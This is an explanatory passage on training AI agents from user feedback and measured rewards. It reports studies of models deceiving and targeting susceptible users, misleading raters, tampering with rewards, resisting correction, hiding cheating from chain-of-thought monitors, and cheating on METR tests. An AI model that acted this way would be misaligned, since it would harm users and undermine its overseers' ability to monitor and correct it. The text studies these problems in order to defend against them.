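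Paid raters don't agree much about matters of taste either. Nie and colleagues had three annotators choose the more engaging reply in each pair. Reward models trained on these choices predicted a randomly picked annotator's choice about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time when all three had agreed. If a company wants to know which joke people find funny, the reactions of a million users may be better evidence than the opinions of a few annotators.

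The first objection to using reactions as reward is that the people who react may not represent all users. If 99.9% of messages get no heart, the reward reflects the habits of the few people who send hearts, and the lack of a heart could mean anything from boredom to complete satisfaction. Users who send many hearts also influence the reward more than those who send none. A company that uses raters instead can choose them and ask each one for an answer.

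Raters can also look up facts, follow safety rules and fairly judge answers that disappoint the person who asked, which users have no reason to do. Someone who wants help with something dangerous will give a refusal a thumbs-down, and a worried patient may give false reassurance a thumbs-up. An agent trained on such reactions can also learn to manipulate the users who are easiest to influence.

How much of the reward should come from users' reactions depends mostly on whether users can recognise a good result by the time they react. They usually can with a code suggestion or a joke, so their reactions can supply much of the reward. But users often can't tell at that point whether medical advice is good or a claim is true, so a company should then take its main reward from qualified raters or fact checks, and use reactions only to choose between answers that have already passed that review.

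## When the agent can influence the people who reward it

If a person's approval is the reward, an agent can earn more reward by doing better work. It can also change what the person believes or wants, so that the same work gets a higher rating, or interfere with the system that records the rating. A travel assistant, for example, could book a flight, falsely tell the user it has booked one, or write a five-star rating into the company's database.

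The learning objective doesn't distinguish between these ways of earning reward. If a lie about a booking earns a thumbs-up, training makes the lie more likely, just as it would make a real booking more likely. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the agent only has to produce the lie once by chance and get a better rating than usual.

### A harm that the average hides

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Of these, 98 rate honest help 0.8 and flattery 0.5, while the other two rate honest help 0.2 and flattery 1.0. Honest help for everyone earns an average of (98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.788, and flattery for everyone earns 0.51. If the chatbot can't distinguish between users, it earns the most by being honest with all of them. Once it can tell them apart, it earns the most by flattering the two and helping the rest, for an average of (98 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0) / 100 = 0.804.

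The average rises by only 0.016, which the company would probably take as a small improvement. Looking at each user's ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the two users who get flattery are now the most satisfied.

Flattering a user raises the chatbot's average reward if the probability p that the user prefers flattery is above 27%, because flattery gains 0.8p and loses 0.3(1 − p) on average. Only 2% of users prefer flattery, so to reach that threshold the chatbot needs a cue that is about 18 times as common among users who prefer flattery as among those who don't. What people write about themselves could provide one.

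### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model answered simulated users, other language models supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. There were four settings:

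- Emotional support: the user wants to do something harmful and likes encouragement.
- Bookings: every attempt to book fails, but the user can't see the error.
- Advice: the user is unsure about a harmful choice, and gives higher ratings after making it.
- Politics: the user likes the chatbot to agree.

When all users gave such feedback, harmful behaviour increased in all four settings, usually within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the model learned to claim it had made the booking, to discourage the user from travelling, or to act as if nothing had gone wrong. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the disadvantages of the harmful choice.

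Williams and colleagues then changed the emotional-support setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behave appropriately with the rest. It still did so when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so it could learn from other cues.

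The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

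Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a company relying on these tests could think it had solved the problem.

Some of the trained models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the models intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reaches an answer.

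This is good evidence that training can teach an agent to find and exploit susceptible users, but it doesn't show how common such users are. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The conversations had only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether more turns would make the harm worse. The results held for other models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that real users' ratings may favour flattery too.

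### Raters who approve wrong answers

Paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. But it can still learn what persuades raters in general. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with real people. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

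In one task, a language model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it if a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

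The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, and could earn more by judging correctly. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
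| Questions, reward model for arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. In the first case, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and made fewer self-contradictory arguments. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

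The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes weren't simply due to carelessness. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct outputs, and their incorrect outputs misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models didn't see the passages. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether an answer was right, so the main thing left to learn was how to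 sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. Access to the full text made a large difference, since accuracy remained close to chance when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes.

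Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues' results still show that real raters accepted more wrong outputs after this training. But the results are weaker evidence about ordinary training on human preferences, where developers try to give the model and its judge enough information to recognise a correct answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

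Two newer studies measured how conversations with language models affect people, without using their reactions to train the models. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people's stated beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points after they talked to GPT-4o, and by 15.8 points in a second group of 115 people who talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't measure how well a model could push people towards a chosen view. The standardised effects were small, about 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations.

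*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the UK, the US and India, and some of the decisions had real stakes. Both measurements matter for training on approval, because such training can strengthen a tactic only if the model sometimes tries it and people sometimes reward it.

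### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that learns its reward function from people while it acts may be able to influence which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. The parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career, so the child will get a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and only 1 if it is "doctor".

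If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Suppose asking her mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. She still asks her mother, because she then gets 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker reward function, compared with 1 under the doctor reward function if she asks her father. She accepts this loss only to get an easier goal, although under either goal she would score higher by asking her father.

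A process is unriggable if the agent's choices can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn. This would be true if each parent independently had a 50% chance of giving either answer, because the child would have an equal chance of learning each reward function whichever parent she asked.

But this condition doesn't rule out all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. The chance that the reward is for white winning is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent gains from the swap, because losing is much easier than winning.

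To rule this out, the reward function must depend only on facts that the agent can't affect. The agent's actions can then provide evidence about the right reward function but can't change it. Armstrong and colleagues call this uninfluenceable and write it as

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum is over the possible environments μ. In the career example, the condition holds if the parents always agree. Asking either one then just tells the child which environment she is in.

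The researchers tested these ideas in a grid of 12 squares, where an agent could ask a parent or go straight to the money or the stethoscope. In one test, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". But until it asked, its reward function was an equal mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so it took the money without asking either parent. It earned 4.9 under its own reward function but −0.1 under the correct one.

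Their remedy is to use the reward function that the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother. The agent's real actions could no longer change which reward function was used, and in the test above it went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to use the goals its user would have stated if she had never talked to it.

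This remedy requires a suitable default policy and a reliable way to estimate what would have happened under it. The designer must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle much of this in advance. The theorems hold for any agent that fits their assumptions, but the experiments only illustrate the theorems, because the researchers built the incentive to avoid questions into the grid.

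### Tampering with the reward itself

Reward tampering means getting high reward by changing the process that produces it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the reward function and changing the information it receives. An agent could change the function by editing its code or influencing the feedback that trains it. It could change the information by covering a camera. Ordinary reward hacking exploits a mistake in the reward without changing the process that produces it.

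In one example, at every time step an agent gets +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock in a goal area. If it can bring in one diamond and three rocks, it earns 1 per step by bringing in only the diamond. If it first edits its reward code so that rocks count as +1, it can bring in everything and receive 4 per step. An agent that chooses plans by the reward it expects to receive will therefore edit the code.

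The remedy is to judge each plan's predicted results by the current reward function. One diamond and three rocks are worth 1 − 3 = −2 under the current function, so editing the code is now worse than bringing in only the diamond.

This remedy assumes that the agent can predict the results of its plans and score them before acting. An agent that repeats whatever earned reward in the past doesn't do this. If it happened to edit the code and received a reward of 4, an ordinary update would make it more likely to edit the code again.

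The current reward function also has to be right. Suppose the designer realises that she wants the rocks after all and prepares to correct the function. If the agent predicts that the correction will make it collect rocks, and scores that result by the current function, it has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such updates as tampering too.

Judging plans by the current reward function helps when the user's reactions train a reward model, because the agent then has less to gain from changing what that model will learn. It doesn't stop flattery if the current function just counts thumbs-up, because a flattering plan still gets a high score. It also doesn't stop an agent from fooling its sensors, which needs a separate remedy.

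Everitt and colleagues support their remedies with diagrams whose arrows show which events can affect which others. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through an event to the agent's reward, the agent has nothing to gain by causing that event. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists. The conclusion also depends on the diagram being accurate, and a designer could easily leave out an arrow when drawing one for a real system.

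### Rewards from measured outcomes

Another approach is to reward an agent for the results of its actions instead of people's opinions of them. A language tutor rewarded for a student's exam score gains little by telling a weak student that her Spanish is excellent. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), call such rewards "grounded". They also argue that when experts judge actions in advance, the agent can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate.

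No single measurement suits every goal, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function in which a neural network chooses and combines measurements to match what the user wants. This creates two levels of optimisation, in which the agent learns to improve the measurements while the network is adjusted to increase the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning.

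Suppose a fitness assistant's reward weights a step score at 80% and a sleep score at 20%. A hard training plan scores 0.9 for steps and 0.4 for sleep, while a gentler plan scores 0.6 and 0.8. The hard plan earns 0.80 and the gentler one 0.64, so the assistant recommends the hard plan. The user reports that she is exhausted, and the system changes the weights to 50% each. The hard plan now earns 0.65 and the gentler one 0.70, so the assistant recommends the gentler plan instead.

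Silver and Sutton see this ability to correct the reward as a safety benefit. If an agent causes concern or distress, the system can change its reward function before the harm becomes severe. They acknowledge that agents acting independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

Critics object that the agent can gain by pressing the user for approval. In the fitness example, the assistant receives a reward of 0.80 while the user doesn't complain and at most 0.70 after the weights change. An assistant that could foresee the change would get more reward by persuading or pressuring her not to complain. It could also falsify the measurements, for instance by getting her to put the step counter on her dog. If user satisfaction is the agent's overall objective, as Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote, the agent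 benefits even more directly from getting her to report that she is satisfied.

Critics add that changing the weights helps only if at least one set of weights is safe, and that none will be if every available measurement rewards some harmful behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough. They worry most about a future agent that can make long-term plans and treats human correction as an obstacle to plan around.

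One reply is that human feedback would stop the cruder forms of pressure. A weak agent that tried to bully its user would get a bad rating long before it could succeed, so it would learn not to try. The critics answer that a good learner can find exceptions to what it learned early on. A chess program learns that losing its queen is usually bad, but it can also discover positions where sacrificing the queen wins.

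Another reply is that coercion is less worrying than other failures. An agent might learn a goal that fits its past rewards but makes it act wrongly in new situations, or make proposals that look good to people but don't work. The critics respond that an agent that keeps learning can correct many of its mistakes in new situations. The exceptions are mistakes it can't undo and mistakes in situations it has learned to avoid.

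Some people are more optimistic because developers need to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable agents, and the same methods might prevent manipulation. Others expect those methods to work in every case developers test and then fail in a more extreme one. An agent also won't necessarily tamper with its reward just because it knows how. Many people avoid addictive drugs because of what they already value, even though they know the drugs would feel good. An agent might similarly reject tampering if its existing estimates of value made tampering look bad.

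In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to deceive and steer simulated users to get better ratings, which supports part of the objection. But the models' reward didn't include measured outcomes, and the researchers didn't test whether the models would coerce users or resist correction. The critics' more extreme predictions are based on argument rather than experiment, and so is Silver and Sutton's claim that user feedback can often correct a bad reward in time. Researchers could test part of this dispute by training an agent on the two-level reward with simulated users, some of whom withdraw their complaints under pressure, and checking whether the agent learns to pressure them.

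## Checking the trained agent and correcting the reward

The training algorithm favours whatever earned more reward before, so a rising reward shows that the algorithm is working, but not that the agent is getting better at its task. A chart of the reward alone would have shown progress when Meta's chatbot earned more hearts while saying goodbye too early, and when Cursor's agent avoided negative rewards by sending broken commands.

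A team has to compare the reward with something else to tell whether the agent is making progress or exploiting the reward. In the theory of reward hacking, the reward used in training is a proxy for the true reward, an ideal function that would rank every policy as the designer would. Nobody can write down the true reward for most tasks, but it helps to ask when a proxy could safely replace it.

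### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

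Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. This reward is hackable because the robot earns 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which she would value at 2.

If she rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, her reward is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. The robot can raise its reward only by cleaning more of those two rooms, and the most she can lose in exchange is a clean kitchen, which she values no more than a clean attic or a clean bedroom.

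This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house on 40% of days and does nothing on the rest. On average, it earns 0.8 and the owner gets 1.2. If it cleans only the attic every day, it earns 1 and she gets 1. The reward is higher for cleaning only the attic, even though she prefers the random policy.

The same trick works against almost any proxy. Each policy has a position on a scale from 0 (the worst policy) to 1 (the best). Cleaning only the attic is at 1/3 on the owner's scale and 1/2 on the proxy's. A weighted coin toss between the best and worst policies has a position equal to the chance of picking the best, so the robot can choose any chance between 1/3 and 1/2, such as 40%. The owner then prefers the coin toss to cleaning only the attic, while the proxy gives the attic the higher return. The trick fails only if every policy has the same position on both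 scales, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

A robot that tosses a coin once a day has to remember the result, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the conclusion also holds for policies without memory, which choose each action at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A proxy is unhackable over all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

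The result still holds if we consider only well-trained agents. It applies to the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, however small, and to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

### What the theorem means for a real training run

The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that training will make it. The definition of hackability also counts cases that hardly matter, and Skalse and colleagues describe it as arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable if some policy earns little proxy reward but a lot of true reward, even if the agent would never find that policy. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes and is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The definition ignores the size of the loss too, so a trivial loss counts as much as a disaster.

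A short training run can be safe with a hackable proxy. A run produces only a finite number of policies, and finite sets usually have unhackable proxies that differ meaningfully from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that such a proxy exists if the policies' visit counts, meaning how often they take each action in each state, don't all lie on a single line. This corrects a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which required only that at least two of the policies behave differently. That condition is too weak. If there are only two policies, for example, any reward that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

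This is little help when writing a reward, because the designer can't list in advance the policies that training will produce. But after training, she can compare the trained policy with the one it would replace. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee of this limited kind for a proxy that its method has corrected using feedback. The corrected proxy and the true reward don't rank the proxy's best policy and a reference policy in opposite orders.

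Reward hacking is common enough in experiments to justify the comparison. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validate the trained policy before deploying it.

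### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training against a proxy for so long that the true measure falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when this happens to language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of people.

This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

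They plotted both scores against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α measures how quickly the score rises at first, and β measures how strongly it bends back down. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the second formula, the gold score is 0.75 at a distance of 1 and reaches its peak of 1 at a distance of 2. It then falls to 0.75 at 3 and returns to its starting value of 0 at 4.

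Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, score 2 points above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is false, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

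The gold score falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the answers change. Length is a typical cause. If longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

Several of their results bear on how to spend a budget:

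- Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, and so were those trained on more comparisons.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size.
- Going through the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.
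- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance, but not the gold score.

The last result surprised people who relied on the penalty, but Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend on the algorithm's settings. They also tested policies of only two sizes.

The gold model stands in for human raters, but it is probably easier to imitate than a group of people, because it resembles the proxies in design and always ranks the same pair the same way. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they really want. Finally, the policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advise caution in applying their curves to agents that could.

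Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance. It didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

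### How far picking the best answer moves a policy

Best-of-n sampling changes which answers users see without changing the model's weights. A simple formula gives the distance between the resulting policy and the starting policy.

Give each answer a percentile v, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer the starting policy could write to 1 for the highest. The starting policy is equally likely to produce any percentile. For the best of n answers to be at v, one answer has to be there and the other n − 1 have to be below it, which makes that percentile n vⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

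∫₀¹ n vⁿ⁻¹ log(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers per prompt | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that there are so many possible answers that no two share a percentile. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the best of four samples is the better answer 15 times in 16, and the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64.

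In best-of-n sampling, going from 4 to 16 answers takes four times as much computation but adds only 1.2 to the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much faster. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed a larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. A team can therefore use the divergence to compare two runs of one method, but not to decide which of two methods has optimised harder.

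Best-of-n sampling is also an easy way to test a reward model before training on it. The team can use the reward model to pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers, then ask people which picks they prefer. If people don't prefer the best of 64 to the best of 16, the reward model already ranks answers poorly among those the starting policy can write. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

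### A procedure for checking

The gold score in these experiments played a role that every real project needs to fill. It took no part in the training, so it could show when training had gone too far. A team can do the same in five steps:

1. Keep at least one measure of success out of the reward. A coding agent could have a second set of tests, and a shop could count returned orders.
2. Save versions of the agent during training, and plot the measure and the reward for each one.
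3. Stop where the two part, and go back to the version that did best on the measure.
4. Read samples of behaviour. Include random ones, the ones with the highest reward, and the ones whose reward has risen most since the last version.
5. Ask people who didn't supply the training data to compare the trained agent with the one it would replace, without telling them which is which.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot on a reward model. For each saved version, the company asks people to compare it with the starting version 400 times.

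| Training steps | Average reward | Choices in favour of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 58% |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 53% |

With 400 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points. The drop from 64% to 62% could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 53% is too large for that. The company should release the version from step 2,000, even though its reward is the second lowest in the table.

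The quality of fresh judgements depends on the conditions in which people make them, as Wen and colleagues showed with hurried raters. A team should give at least some of its raters enough time and information to find out whether an answer is correct.

A measure also becomes less reliable each time the team uses it to choose between versions of the agent. Picking the best of 50 versions by their score on a set of hidden tests favours versions that happen to suit those tests. Repeated selection is a slow form of training on the measure, so it makes sense to reserve another set of tests and use it only once, at the end.

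No set of tests covers failures that nobody has thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use inside the company, which existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned what it had learned into new tests, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. By December, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company was combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

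### Evidence to keep out of the reward

A measure that reveals bad behaviour can become useless if a team adds it to the reward, as teams will be tempted to do. The best-studied case is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Models sometimes write there that they are about to cheat, so it is useful to monitor.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for passing a program's tests. It passes 30% of the time if it works honestly and every time if it cheats. The team has a grader read the agent's chain of thought and deduct 1 whenever it mentions cheating. Honest work earns 0.3 on average, cheating openly earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Training will favour the last of these if the agent ever tries it. The grader would then detect no cheating, even though the agent was still cheating.

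OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for training the company's most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. One guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. The company can still monitor the reasoning, as long as what it finds doesn't affect the reward. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

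This rule is easy to break by accident. During some of the training for recent OpenAI models, graders could see the chain of thought. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and found little sign that it had. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. This evidence comes from one developer and a limited amount of such grading, and stronger pressure on the reasoning could have a larger effect.

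A team that keeps evidence out of the reward gives up a signal that could have corrected the agent directly. A reasonable compromise is to use that evidence to find the fault, and then change the part of the reward that caused it. In the example above, the team would fix the program's tests so that cheating no longer passed, and would still keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR considers OpenAI's restraint a reassuring sign. Because the bad behaviour was fairly open, it expects that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

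### Hacking in training and cheating in a test

An agent can exploit a scorer during training or during a test. In training, the next update makes the exploit more likely, so a team that finds it has to correct the reward and deal with what the agent has already learned. No update follows a test, so an exploit there spoils the measurement but doesn't change the agent. The team then has to rescore the results, and can't assume that any particular reward taught the agent to cheat.

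*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether models that learn to hack a reward during training also begin to misbehave in ways the reward never encouraged. Scores for such misbehaviour rose clearly at about the time a model began to hack, and models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The timing suggests that hacking caused the wider misbehaviour, though other changes during training could have contributed.

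The experiments also tested "inoculation" prompts, which are instructions during training that present the hack as acceptable. Models trained with these prompts misbehaved much less than other models that hacked, and their scores were close to those of models that had never hacked. This may be because an agent that hacks with permission learns only the hack, while one that hacks against its instructions also learns to disregard what people want. The prompts limit how far the misbehavior spreads but don't correct the faulty reward.

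In another attempted remedy, the researchers trained a model on artificial documents until it held that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model kept this view under hostile questioning and in debate, but the belief didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. A team that checks its agent by asking about its views could therefore fail to predict how it will behave.

METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from a test that estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt to do better as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

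| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

The way cheating is scored can alone change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those five tasks are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. None of these rates measures how many of the five tasks it could have solved honestly.

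METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement. It believes the model is not far ahead of its rivals, judging from other benchmarks and the long-term trend. It also notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

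Agents can become interested mainly in the scorer. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Choosing a correction

Once a check has found a fault in the reward, a team has several ways to correct it.

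| Correction | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier | Gao and colleagues' curves show a clear peak | Gives up any real gains that would have come later |
| Lower the weight of the exploited term | Meta's chatbot used "bye" less often with a weight of 0.1 than with 0.3 | The fault remains, and so does a smaller reward for exploiting it |
| Replace a weight with a constraint | In theory, constraints can express some goals that a weighted sum can't | Someone has to set the limit, and the measure behind it has to be sound |
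| Use several reward models | Helps if they make different mistakes, and their disagreements show where to ask people | More computing, and no protection from a shared mistake |
| Collect fresh feedback | Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent failed when all the feedback came at the start | People have to keep judging new behaviour |
| Repair the loophole | Cursor gave broken commands a negative reward | The agent may find another loophole |

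A constraint can prevent a popular feature from offsetting harm elsewhere. With a minimum helpfulness score of 1.5, for example, only the baseline version of Meta's chatbot would have passed, however many hearts the other two received. But if the constraint restricts what the agent can do to increase its reward, the agent can also learn to get a passing score from the helpfulness model without being helpful, so the held-out checks are still necessary.

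When a team combines several reward models, using the lowest score can guard against one model's mistake better than using the average. Suppose two of three models correctly give a bad answer −1, while the third wrongly gives it 6. The average is 1.33, which beats a good answer that gets 1 from all three. If the reward is the lowest score, the bad answer gets −1 and the good one still gets 1. The lowest score gives no protection if all three models have learned to score longer answers higher, which is likely if they were trained on the same comparisons. It also gives a low reward to unusual answers that two models rate highly but the third, unfamiliar with such answers, rates low.

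Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. If a team splits a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

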